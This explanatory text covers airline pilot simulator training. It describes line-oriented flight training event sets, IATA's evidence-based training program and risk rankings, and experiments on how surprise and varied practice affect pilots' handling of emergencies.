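ATA divides the Seattle flight into five event sets, each covering a segment of the trip. An event set consists of a trigger, possible distractions and supporting events. The trigger is the condition that starts the main problem. In the third event set, the trigger is the failed engine, and heavy radio traffic would be a suitable distraction. The supporting events give the crew more chances to use the relevant skills.

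Designers start with the skills they want to see, some technical and some from CRM, and then look for incidents that call for them. They can find ideas in safety reports from real flights (evidence-based training later used such data much more). Experienced pilots rate the importance of each type of behavior in each event set from 1 to 5, and the designers keep the behaviors rated 4 or higher. At least two crews fly the whole scenario before the airline uses it. These crews have often disagreed with the raters about which behaviors mattered.

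Dividing a flight into event sets also made it possible to grade the flight. Under the Advanced Qualification Program, the FAA let airlines replace the fixed requirements with their own training, provided that they tested pilots' proficiency. The test is a line operational evaluation, which resembles LOFT but is graded. Evaluators would have too much to watch if they judged every skill throughout the flight, so they concentrate on a few in each event set.

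The evaluator uses written criteria to judge the outcome of each event set. In the first part of the Seattle flight, a crew fails if it is completely unaware of how winter weather affects the aircraft's performance, or if it is unprepared for the rising ground. The evaluator doesn't grade communication or decision making separately, but discusses them afterward as reasons for a poor result. This makes grading simpler, but a disorganized crew can pass by luck, and a good crew may play safe and look for the answer it thinks the evaluator prefers. These sessions mattered most to crews' careers, but the airlines did not videotape them because of legal and other sensitivities, so crews were debriefed without one of the best aids.

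### Scenarios assembled by computer

Eastern had six scenarios for each type of aircraft, and a crew that had just flown one could tell the next crew about it. Knowing the scenario in advance spoils the training, and in a graded flight it also makes the result misleading. A crew that knows an engine will fail near Seattle, for example, can study the weather at Eugene the night before.

Beach described part of the solution in 1979. Eastern was experimenting with storing short modules in a computer, each built around a problem that could have serious consequences if mishandled. When a crew needed extra training, an instructor would select suitable modules and link them into a flight. Beach wanted to tailor the training to the crew and did not mention secrecy.

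Event sets were better suited to this because designers had defined and checked each one separately. In 1997, Clint Bowers, Florian Jentsch and colleagues described a method for producing "rapidly reconfigurable" evaluations from them. A computer selects tested event sets for each phase of a flight and combines them into a scenario. With six event sets for each of five phases, there would be 6⁵, or 7,776, possible flights. The software has to check that the event sets fit together, because many combinations would make no sense. An icy departure can't lead into a summer thunderstorm an hour later, and an early fault might disable equipment that a later event needs. But if even one combination in twenty worked, an airline would have almost 400 scenarios, and a crew that heard about one would learn little about the one it was going to fly.

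The flights also have to be about equally hard, or a pilot's grade will depend on which flight the pilot gets. Instructors can rate the difficulty of each event set, and the software can then reject any combination whose total is too high or too low. This is a sensible approximation, but flights with the same total can still differ greatly. Suppose one flight has event sets rated 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3, and another has 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5. Both add up to 14, but the second crew meets its two hardest problems one after the other, just before landing. Separate ratings also don't show when problems make each other worse, as they did on the Seattle flight. Test flights would show this, but no airline could have two crews fly hundreds of scenarios in advance.

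This method lies between a scripted scenario and random selection. People write every fault in the library, but the computer can present a crew with a new combination of them, possibly one that no designer had considered.

### Whether LOFT works

Crews generally liked LOFT. Northwest gave its pilots a questionnaire, and one wrote that he had learned "how easy it is to compound ignorance with damned foolishness." Many others also said they had caused most of their own difficulties. These comments suggest that pilots noticed their mistakes, but not that they made fewer afterward. ATA considered pilots a good source on their attitudes but a questionable one on their performance.

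By 1989, airlines had spent ten years and a lot of money on CRM. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990), most of them from the University of Texas and NASA, examined whether it worked. They relied mainly on questionnaires about pilots' attitudes and on trained observers' ratings of crews in simulators and on regular flights. Attitudes and ratings both improved after airlines introduced CRM training and LOFT. A minority of pilots rejected the training, and some had worse attitudes afterward.

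The ratings are the stronger evidence because observers recorded what crews did, not what they said they believed, but the ratings also have weaknesses. Observers who support the program may see what they hope to see. Airlines usually introduced LOFT together with CRM courses, so it is hard to tell how much LOFT contributed by itself. Crews who do better in a simulated flight after practicing in simulated flights may also have partly learned how such sessions go, for example that something will go wrong.

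Nobody has measured how many accidents LOFT prevented, in part because serious accidents are so rare. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights can expect five in a decade. If LOFT cut the rate in half, the airline could expect two or three. But even if LOFT had no effect, the airline would have two or fewer in about one decade out of eight by chance. Combining data from many airlines would reduce the role of chance, but it would not separate LOFT's effect from those of improvements in aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control during the same years.

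In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots unable to move the flight controls. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, with help from an instructor who was traveling as a passenger, and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived. No script had included this failure, and accident investigators later thought it impractical to train crews to land an aircraft in that condition. The captain, Alfred Haynes, gave much of the credit to CRM training, but this is one captain's opinion about one flight, and a crew without the training might have cooperated just as well.

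## Evidence-based training

Line-oriented flight training changed how airlines ran simulator sessions, but regulators still required many airlines to spend simulator time on a fixed list of maneuvers. Evidence-based training (EBT) changes how airlines decide what to practice in recurrent training, the sessions that qualified pilots return for throughout their careers. Designers choose the topics from accident reports and other safety data. They use these topics to develop pilots' competencies, a small set of general skills that should also help with problems the pilots have never practiced.

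### The complaint about the old checks

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, objected that regulators had based the list of maneuvers on evidence from early jets. According to IATA's *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training* (2021), crews used to such predictable exercises had trouble in real operations with events as ordinary as a go-around (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with all engines working, because they didn't expect it. An aircraft with all engines working climbs and accelerates much faster than one with a failed engine, so practicing one kind of go-around prepares crews poorly for the other.

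Nutter and Rethinasamy (2023), who both advise aircraft manufacturers on pilot training, argue in *Outdated Training?* that regulators kept adding tasks to the list in response to accidents, and that airlines hurried through them to comply. In 2021, 20 fatal airline accidents killed 176 people, and they say that legally qualified crews were flying flyable aircraft in all of them. This shows that passing the checks did not guarantee safety, but not that different training would have prevented the accidents.

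### From the 2013 manual to the data reports

IATA began the EBT project as part of a training initiative it launched in 2007. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, published a manual that airlines could follow instead of traditional recurrent training. IATA published the supporting data in 2014. Its analysts considered 3,045 accident and incident reports from 1962 to 2010, but they had little data on the newest generation of aircraft.

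The 2021 amendment filled much of that gap. IATA's team considered 770 reports from 2008 to 2017 and kept 184. They dropped reports in which the crew played no part, such as many ground and turbulence events, and reports that had too little information or were in a language the analysts couldn't read. Three instructors read each remaining report separately, then agreed on which threats and errors had contributed. A threat is a difficulty from outside the crew, such as ice or a broken part, and an error is something the crew did or failed to do.

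IATA compared the results with 563 accidents from 2010 to 2020 in its worldwide database. It also surveyed pilots and, by coincidence, received 563 replies. The survey asked how likely each threat or error was, how serious it would be for a pilot without training, and how much training would help. Airlines that already used EBT reviewed the findings against their own records.

The analysts grouped aircraft into generations by technology. Second-generation jets include the Boeing 727. Third-generation jets have electronic displays and computers that manage the flight, and fourth-generation jets add fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces and help keep the aircraft within safe limits. IATA gives average fatal accident rates of 0.7 per million flights for the second generation, 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth.

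Pilots of a 727 and an Airbus A350 may need different practice. This grouping allows for that, but it is still coarse. The third generation includes both the MD-80 of the 1980s and the much newer Boeing 737 MAX. IATA also had too little new data on turboprops and older jets to recommend new training frequencies for them.

### How IATA ranked the risks

For each generation, the analysts calculated how often a threat or error appeared in fatal accidents, other accidents and incidents, adjusting for the number of flights. If *F*, *N* and *I* are those three frequencies, the risk score is

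5 × (5*F* + 3*N* + *I*).

The factor of 5 outside the brackets only puts the result on a convenient scale. The numbers inside give a fatal accident five times the weight of an incident. For errors in flying the aircraft by hand, the figures for fourth-generation jets were 2.32, 11.59 and 7.53 percent, which gives

5 × (5 × 0.0232 + 3 × 0.1159 + 0.0753) ≈ 2.7.

This was the highest score for that generation. Manual handling also ranked first for third-generation jets, and for both generations in the worldwide database. Other high-scoring problems were missed callouts (the standard phrases pilots use to alert each other), poor communication between pilots, deliberate departures from procedure, and failure to go around when an approach went wrong. Engine failure was not in the top ten on any of these lists, which supports the complaint about the old checks.

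The pilots in the survey ranked windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and related conditions first for both generations of jet. They ranked manual handling tenth for fourth-generation jets and outside the top ten for third-generation jets. The survey ranking doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from the accident reports, because the survey asked about the danger to an untrained pilot, while most of the pilots in the accident reports had presumably practiced for windshear.

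The order also depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. Among fourth-generation jets, deliberate departures from procedure ranked fourth and lack of visual reference ninth. If a fatal accident counted 50 times as much as an incident, instead of five times, lack of visual reference would rank above deliberate departures. Some scores rest on very few events. In the 184 reports, terrain was a factor in only two events involving fourth-generation jets, and the condition of the runway or taxiway in only one.

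IATA's experts therefore compared the sources instead of turning the scores directly into a timetable, and recommended more frequent training in four topics. They wanted pilots of both third- and fourth-generation jets to practice preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft reaches an abnormal attitude or speed, at least every year instead of once in three years. A separate IATA study had found 64 accidents from 2009 to 2018 in which crews lost control in flight. These caused 2,462 of the 4,075 deaths in airline accidents over that period. The experts recommended the same change for training on windshear in fourth-generation jets, and on terrain and runway conditions in third-generation jets.

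### Three years in the simulator

IATA's *Evidence-Based Training Implementation Guide* (2024) describes a program of 48 simulator hours over three years. Pilots attend a module every six months, usually two four-hour sessions on consecutive days. Each module has three phases.

The first session starts with the evaluation phase, in which the crew flies all or part of a realistic trip that is not meant to be especially hard. The instructor grades both pilots and looks for weaknesses to work on in the rest of the module.

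The maneuvers training phase comes next and keeps physical skills fresh. Pilots abandon a takeoff, continue one after an engine failure, and fly an approach, a go-around and a landing with a failed engine. EBT gave airlines a reason to spend less of their time on these older exercises, but the guide still lists them for every module, so pilots practice engine failures twice a year.

Scenario-based training fills the second session. The crew deals with bad weather, system faults and other problems during simulated airline flights, and the instructor can adjust the training based on the evaluation. Suppose a captain made good decisions in the evaluation but didn't explain them to the first officer. The instructor could emphasize a scenario in which the captain needs the first officer to find an airport and calculate the landing distance while the captain deals with a fault. Pierobon (2023),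 in *Plotting a Training Course*, compares this phase to LOFT, but notes that LOFT focuses more on the group's performance.

The schedule assigns each topic one of three frequencies. For third- and fourth-generation jets, "A" topics, including adverse weather, automation, manual flying and unstable approaches, appear in every module. "B" topics, such as system malfunctions, terrain and windshear, appear at least three times in three years. "C" topics, which include fire, traffic, a pilot who becomes incapacitated, and an engine failure as part of a scenario rather than as a maneuver, need to appear only once in that period.

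Every evidence-based training (EBT) module should contain a surprise. IATA advises designers to vary the type and timing of events so that pilots don't get used to them. It doesn't want individual instructors to improvise these variations, partly for fairness. Most failures in EBT are therefore still scripted, although the instructor has some freedom to adapt the later phases.

### Nine competencies

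The evaluation is meant to show why a pilot did well or badly, and not only whether the aircraft stayed within limits. IATA uses nine competencies:

- applying knowledge
- applying procedures and following regulations
- communication
- managing the flight path with automation
- managing the flight path by hand
- leadership and teamwork
- problem solving and decision making
- situation awareness and management of information
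- workload management

ICAO's framework lists the same competencies except knowledge. Each competency has a set of observable behaviors. For communication, these include listening actively and checking that the other person has understood important information.

The instructor takes notes during the flight, matches them to the behaviors and looks for the cause of any weakness. The grade for a competency depends on how many of the relevant behaviors the pilot showed, how often, and how well the pilot managed threats and errors as a result. An ordinary pilot needs at least a 3 ("adequate") on a five-point scale. An airline may require a 4 in some competencies from pilots who want to become instructors.

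This is harder to grade than a deviation from a set altitude. If a first officer notices that the aircraft is too fast on its approach but mentions it late, one instructor might blame communication, another situation awareness, and a third leadership and teamwork. IATA traces monitoring and cross-checking to ten behaviors in six competencies. The instructor's choice affects what the pilot practices next.

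Airlines try to reduce differences in how instructors grade by training them together and comparing their grades. European guidance sets a minimum of 14 hours for the EBT instructor course, and one airline's course has instructors grade pilots on video and discuss the results. Such exercises can show whether instructors agree, but not whether the agreed grade is right or predicts how the pilot will handle a real emergency.

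### One fault for a whole class

Training programs traditionally grouped faults by aircraft system, such as hydraulics or landing gear, and airlines checked them off one by one. EBT designers instead group faults by what they demand of the crew, concentrating on those that would significantly challenge even a proficient crew and leaving simpler ones to other training. The groups and examples below come from IATA's guide.

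| Group | Demand on the crew | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | Act or decide at once | Fire, loss of cabin pressure at high altitude, brake failure on landing |
| Complexity | Work through a procedure with several possible paths | Multiple hydraulic failures, smoke or fumes |
| Degraded control | Fly an aircraft that handles abnormally | Jammed flight controls, flaps that do not work |
| Lost instruments | Manage without the usual readings | Unreliable airspeed, loss of fuel indications |
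| Management of consequences | Deal with the effects long after the first response | Fuel leak, limits on speed or altitude |

Each pilot should handle at least one fault from every group each year. A fault can belong to several groups, but a pilot should still get at least four faults a year. IATA treats proficiency with one fault as equivalent to proficiency with others with the same characteristics.

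At least three experts on the aircraft decide which faults belong together. In one method, each expert rates every fault from 0 to 5 on each of the five characteristics. They average the ratings, discuss them and agree on a final score. They also choose a cutoff above which a characteristic counts. They can instead start from the manufacturer's analysis, such as the one Airbus publishes for the A320.

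Unreliable airspeed and the loss of the fuel indications are two faults in the lost-instruments group. If three experts rate the loss of instruments at 5, 5 and 4 for the airspeed fault and at 3, 4 and 3 for the fuel fault, the averages are 4.7 and 3.3. If the experts keep these scores and set the cutoff at 3, both faults belong in the group, and either can replace the other. With a cutoff of 4, the fuel fault would not belong.

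With both faults, the pilots have to notice that a reading is missing or wrong, stop relying on it and work from other information instead. With unreliable airspeed, they set an engine power and nose angle known to produce a safe speed, then compare the instruments to find out which are wrong. With no fuel indications, they can subtract the fuel the engines have burned from the amount loaded before departure. They then have to keep checking for the rest of the flight.

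But the airspeed fault may leave the pilots only seconds to stop the aircraft from stalling or flying too fast, and they may have to fly by hand. The fuel calculation can usually wait a few minutes. Handling the fuel fault well shows that a crew can reason with incomplete information, but not that it can control an aircraft without reliable airspeed. The experts would probably also rate the airspeed fault high for immediacy, but the airline could use an engine fire for that group. Under the equivalence rule alone, a pilot could meet the yearly requirement without practicing unreliable airspeed in the simulator.

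IATA's guide partly protects against this by requiring airlines to teach the procedures for any demanding faults they leave out of the simulator sessions, although a classroom or computer course may be enough. A careful designer would also vary the faults from year to year.

The experts rate how demanding each fault is on its own, assuming good weather and a suitable airport nearby. This makes the ratings easier to compare, but they don't reflect how problems can make each other worse, as the stuck valve and the failed engine could on the LOFT flight from Seattle. Scenario designers have to add those combinations themselves.

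The Apollo supervisors also used one simulated fault to represent many causes, because the controllers would respond to all of them in the same way. EBT designers go further and assume that practicing one response helps crews with a different one. An airline could test a grouping by training crews on one fault and then giving them another from the same group without warning. If these crews did no better than crews who had practiced something unrelated, the experts would have reason to split the group.

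### Rules in Europe and elsewhere

European regulators introduced EBT in stages. According to IATA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allowed a mixed version from 2015, in which airlines used EBT topics but kept the elements of the traditional proficiency check. In December 2020, the European Commission adopted rules for the full version, known as baseline EBT. Airlines using it must record whether each pilot is competent, the grade for each competency, and selected details of the pilot's behavior, threats and errors.

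EBT has also spread outside Europe. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has accepted it as an alternative way to meet recurrent training and checking requirements. By January 2024, many countries had added EBT to their regulations, and ICAO had drafted a second edition of its manual. The European rules still used a slightly different table of topics from the one IATA recommended, so airlines had to follow their own regulator's version.

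The United States kept its older Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), in which airlines organize their training by task. According to Halldale's undated paper *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT*, designers break each task down into the knowledge, skills and attitudes it requires, which produces hundreds of narrow competencies. If several tasks require the same competencies, pilots may need to practice only one of those tasks. Like evidence-based training, AQP thus lets one exercise stand for others, but it bases this on a more detailed analysis. AQP covers both initial and recurrent training, and about 90 percent of US airline pilots train under it.

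EBT and AQP overlap in practice. EBT includes a phase of set maneuvers, and AQP includes line operational evaluations, the graded version of LOFT. The FAA has also approved some training built around the broad competencies. By March 2023, both the FAA and EASA had approved Boeing's competency-based courses for the 737, according to Nutter and Rethinasamy.

### Whether EBT works

Supporters make large claims for EBT. IATA says pilots trained this way are more competent and confident. Nutter and Rethinasamy write that competency-based programs routinely improve crew performance significantly, but give no figures. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, reports that experts are beginning to measure the benefits in airline operations.

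In IATA's 2021 review, airlines that used EBT concluded from their own data that the existing topics covered most of the risks they encountered. This finding helps in judging the choice of topics, but it comes from airlines that had already invested in the program, and it doesn't compare their pilots with pilots trained another way.

As with LOFT, rising grades would not prove that EBT works, because pilots may get used to the sessions and instructors may grade more generously. A fair comparison would assign similar crews to EBT or traditional training and later give both groups the same unfamiliar emergency. Graders should not know which training each crew had received.

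Supporters of AQP can point to a better safety record. Halldale says that airlines in the program had gone more than 15 years without a death attributed to pilot error. As with LOFT, other safety improvements may explain part of this. Nine out of ten US airline pilots are also in the program, which leaves few others to compare them with.

### What past data can miss

The accident record partly reflects the training pilots have already had. If engine failures during takeoff rarely lead to accidents, one reason may be that pilots practice them so often. If an airline dropped the exercise because the accidents had disappeared, the accidents might return. It therefore makes sense to keep engine failures in every maneuvers phase, even though they rank low in the data.

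A ranking can also include only factors that analysts have a code for. IATA's list of threats and errors has no code for surprise, so surprise didn't appear in the results of the accident study, the database or the survey. IATA's experts still believed that it had often contributed to accidents, and they recommended including it in every module. They may well be right, but this part of the program is based on their judgment rather than the ranking.

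New hazards are harder to address. The 184 reports ended in 2017, and IATA published its analysis four years later. If an aircraft has a new system that can fail in an unfamiliar way, the accident record will contain nothing about that failure until something goes wrong. Airlines can add their own incident reports and the manufacturer's warnings without waiting for the next data report, but this works only if somebody has noticed the danger.

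ICAO argues that a pilot who masters a limited number of competencies should be able to manage situations that nobody in the industry has foreseen. AQP rests on the same assumption, but Halldale sees little reason to change the program until data show that EBT's broader competencies prepare pilots better for the unexpected. Researchers have tested a narrower version of the idea in simulators by checking whether pilots who practice varied problems handle a new one better.

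## Experiments on expected and unexpected emergencies

Psychologists have tested whether pilots who handle an expected emergency well do as well when it comes without warning. In one small experiment, researchers also tested whether varied practice prepares pilots for a new problem, as supporters of evidence-based training (EBT) assume.

### Familiar emergencies in new forms

In 2013, NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the results. In a realistic 747 simulator, all 18 pilots responded correctly every time to emergencies presented as they were practiced in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in situations that differed from those used in training,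 the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills leave out the first step of a real emergency, recognizing it. Casner recommended varying the emergencies and sometimes surprising pilots with them.

The experiment combined two changes. The pilots had not seen the emergencies in that form and did not know they were coming, so either could explain the mistakes. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, also pointed out that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. The 18 perfect performances are weaker evidence than they seem, because if 15 percent of all 747 pilots would fail the familiar version, a group of 18 would still contain no failures about one time in 20.

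### The same stall with and without warning

Landman's team, from the Dutch research institute TNO and Delft University of Technology, tried to isolate the effect of surprise. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flight hours, each recovered from the same stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose.

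The researchers first explained the FAA's recovery procedure and had the pilots practice it on eight upsets. The pilots repeated the last one until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average.

The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would happen when the aircraft crossed a landmark. To make the other stall unexpected, they deceived the pilots by saying that the second part of the session was about spatial disorientation, in which a pilot misjudges how the aircraft is moving. They asked the pilots to climb over a landmark and notice the sensation of pitching up. Just before the landmark, they asked them to rate their sickness on a scale next to the throttles, which made the pilots look away from the instruments. A simulated tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

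On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at the unexpected stall at 8.4 on average, compared with 1.4 for the expected stall. They also followed the procedure less well when the stall was unexpected. The effect sizes below are values of Cohen's *d*. Researchers usually call a value of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who met the standard when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised | Effect size |
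|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Lower the nose before correcting the roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Lower the nose enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

No pilot met more of these standards when surprised, and six met the same number both times. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Landman and colleagues did not count the delay as a sign of impaired flying, because the pilots had been looking away. The distraction may also explain some of the other errors, since a pilot who looks up to find the aircraft already stalling has less time to do everything in the right order.

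Surprise made the recoveries less correct, but not dangerous. All the pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude, and surprise added fewer than 200 feet to the average loss. Many pilots also missed steps when they expected the stall, so they had not fully mastered the procedure. The researchers therefore could not rule out that surprise would have no effect on better-trained pilots. Casner's findings make this less likely, because those pilots had mastered the emergencies in their usual form and still had difficulty when the form changed.

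### Startle, surprise and the wrong frame

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise, although people often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. A fuel gauge that slowly drifts to an impossible value may surprise a pilot without startling them. Thunder can startle a pilot who knew there was a storm.

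Surprise is common in modern cockpits and usually harmless. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported that their aircraft's automation surprised them about three times a year on average. Only 1 percent of the recorded cases led to damage.

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (2017), by Landman's group, presents a model of how both reactions could impair a pilot. In the model, people interpret a situation using a frame, which is a set of linked knowledge and procedures. The frame determines where pilots look, what they take a reading to mean and which procedures come to mind. If events don't fit the frame, pilots have to find another one, which psychologists call reframing. This takes mental effort, and stress leaves less capacity for it, so a startled pilot may hold on to the wrong frame or switch to another wrong one.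 EASA similarly describes pilots who discard a well-learned procedure for the first thing that comes to mind.

In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, French investigators concluded that the situation startled the pilots, who inadvertently put the plane into a steep climb that eventually led to a stall. All 228 people aboard died. Pilots who know how to recover from a stall can still fail to do it if they don't realize they are in one.

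The stall experiment partly supports this account. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch." Ratings of startle rose much less than ratings of surprise, and ratings of anxiety did not rise significantly, so fear is unlikely to explain most of the errors. But when asked whether they had known immediately how to respond, the pilots gave similar answers for the two stalls, and the small difference was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. If the pilots had been searching for a new frame, they should have noticed more confusion. Perhaps the search was too brief to remember, or they knew what to do but had lost time by looking away. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

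### Predictable and varied practice

These results show that surprise can hurt performance, but not how to train for it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Pilot training review* (2017) found that researchers often described problems such as startle and recommended training, without explaining what the training should contain. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that it was still unclear whether instructors had to surprise pilots or put them under stress. She was about to publish a comparison of predictable training with more variable and unpredictable training.

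Twenty airline pilots, ten in each group, flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which most of them hardly knew. When one engine of such an aircraft loses power, the other turns the nose and rolls the aircraft toward the side with the weaker engine. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft), but these work only if air flows over them fast enough. Below about 80 knots, the rudder and ailerons could no longer balance the full thrust of the good engine.

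Both groups made 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying. Six were takeoffs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with a rudder fault, and four were low passes with an engine failure.

The control group always knew what would fail. Before each takeoff, the researchers also told these pilots when the engine would fail and whether to stop or continue. The control group flew four different runs, repeated several times in blocks. The other group flew 14 different runs, in which the side of the engine failure, its timing and the wind could change. The researchers mixed the three types of problem and told these pilots only that something would go wrong. After the first run of each pair, the researchers explained the fault and how to respond to it.

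For the main test, every pilot took off from an unfamiliar airport and had to fly a circuit and land. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during takeoff. Later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practiced with each type of fault separately, but nobody had taught them how to land with both at once. They had to realize that the aircraft would become uncontrollable as they slowed to land unless they kept the good engine's power low or came in faster than usual.

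Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Of the other eight in the control group, four lost control in the air and four came down off the runway. Three of the control group reacted to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, the control group averaged 56 percent power on the good engine, and the varied-practice group averaged 19 percent. The pilots with varied practice also found the problems easier to understand and less surprising.

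During practice, pilots in the varied group had taken longer than the other group to identify the rudder fault and, at first, the engine failure. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly practice went would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

To find out whether the varied group had simply become used to surprises, the researchers included another one, in which the airspeed indicator showed a speed that fell steadily further below the true one. The groups did not differ significantly in how surprised they were or in how quickly they found the fault, which took both groups about two minutes on average. The benefit of varied practice therefore seems to have come from a better understanding of uneven thrust, not from a general ability to cope with surprises.

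These results support the use of varied scripts but offer less support for the larger claims about EBT. The pilots applied what they had learned to a new combination of related faults, but they showed no clear advantage on an unrelated one. With only nine usable times per group of pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Still, the result gives airlines a reason to be careful about counting practice with one malfunction as practice with another from the same group.

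Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. According to the list of practice runs, the control pilots kept flying after an engine failure only when the left engine had failed. They practiced right-engine failures only in takeoffs they had to abandon. The varied group had practiced flying with either engine failed, and in the test the right engine failed. Two control pilots adjusted the power of the two engines only in the wrong direction, as they might if they had learned the movement for one side. Covering both sides is a benefit of variety, but a predictable program could cover them too.

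### New measurements of startle and surprise

More recent studies have complicated the explanation. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured how much startle and surprise interfered with thinking. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights in a simulated light aircraft. Six of the flights included an event such as a lightning strike, a blank display or cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if even. After each flight, they rated how startled and surprised they had been.

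Startle had a modest effect, with pilots answering 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the five-point startle scale. Surprise was not significantly related to speed, and neither startle nor surprise was significantly related to accuracy. An engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal takeoff, even after the researchers allowed for how startled and surprised the pilots felt, so having to control the aircraft probably mattered more than the shock.

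The null result for surprise is compatible with the stall experiment, because the 2017 study measured whether pilots followed a recovery procedure and the 2026 study measured how fast they did a side task. The statistical model in the 2026 analysis also removed the average differences between the eight flights, which may have removed some of the effect of surprise. Pilots did tend to slow down more on the side task during flights they found more surprising, but those flights were also more startling. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too easy to understand to require much reframing.

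*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese study, compared urgent and minor surprises. In the first experiment, 27 trainees flying a simulated single-engine Cessna experienced both a stall and a brief instrument failure. They strayed further from their assigned speed, altitude and heading during the stall (effect size 0.45), but their heart rates and anxiety did not differ significantly between the two events. In the second experiment, 25 trainees flew a twin-engine simulator. An engine failure worsened their flying and raised their heart rates and anxiety, while a minor fault had little effect.

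These differences don't show how much surprise contributed, because both types of event were unexpected. A stall also changes an aircraft's speed and altitude before the pilot does anything, so some of the measured error came from the failure itself. The researchers attribute the stronger reactions in the twin to its unfamiliarity, but they had also changed the emergency and the trainees. They note that earlier comparisons of expected and unexpected events had produced conflicting results.

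It is also unclear how much experience protects pilots. Chen combined data on 89 airline pilots from four studies and found no significant effect of flight hours on how startled, surprised or stressed they felt. In the 2026 experiment, however, more experienced pilots' answers slowed less. Experienced pilots may feel the same shock but have more attention to spare because flying takes less of it. Chen also thinks the older questionnaires may have been too inaccurate to detect a difference in feelings.

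Some airlines teach pilots a routine for recovering from the shock of an emergency, regardless of which failures the training includes. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about one such routine, the "Reset Method." Pilots reported feeling better prepared and less stressed, but some did not use the method because they felt an urge to act quickly. They also found it hard to fit into emergencies with little time, including upsets. These findings are pilots' opinions, not measurements of their performance.

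### Whether timing or variety helps

An instructor can make a script less predictable by hiding when a fault will occur, hiding which fault it will be, or varying details such as which engine fails and where the wind comes from. Both groups in the 2018 experiment practiced the same three kinds of failure, but their training differed in all of these respects, so we can't tell from the results which one helped. The pilots in the varied group may have learned more because they saw 14 different runs, or because they had to work out each new problem. Landman's explanation involves both. She told PsyPost that in varied and unpredictable training, "you are forced to make sense of what is happening."

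Variety probably accounted for much of the benefit. The test required pilots to understand how speed, power and control were related, which was easier to learn by seeing the relationship under different conditions. Hiding only the timing would have given them practice in noticing a failure, but little reason to think about why the usual response worked. The stall experiment supports some unannounced practice for a different reason. It shows that a pilot who can carry out a procedure on request may do it badly when surprised. But none of its pilots trained with surprises, so it is not evidence that such training would solve the problem.

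Researchers could separate the effects of surprise and variety by training four groups of pilots, one for each combination of announced or unannounced faults and fixed or varied forms of each fault. They would need far more pilots than past experiments used. In the 2018 experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55 to almost 100 percent with varied practice, and from 3 to 56 percent with predictable practice. Varied practice was very likely better in that test, but by an uncertain amount. An experiment of that size could easily miss a smaller benefit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 80 percent, researchers would need almost 40 pilots in each of the two groups being compared.

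These results don't count against scripts, because the researchers had planned every fault in the varied runs and all ten pilots faced the same ones. The runs were unpredictable only to the pilots. An airline could do the same with a few hidden scripts, or with scenarios that a computer assembles from tested parts. The experiment also doesn't show that random selection is better, although engineers who train software by domain randomization vary conditions at random for a similar reason.

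Surprise is harder to provide regularly than variety. Landman's team had to invent a false purpose for the session and distract the pilots at the right moment. An airline can't do this twice a year without its pilots learning to distrust the briefing. Pilots also know that a simulator session will probably include a failure. Variety doesn't depend on deception, so it should stay effective for longer, but it takes simulator time. Pilots may also need some plain repetition first. Landman's team had not determined when in training to introduce variety, or how much to use.

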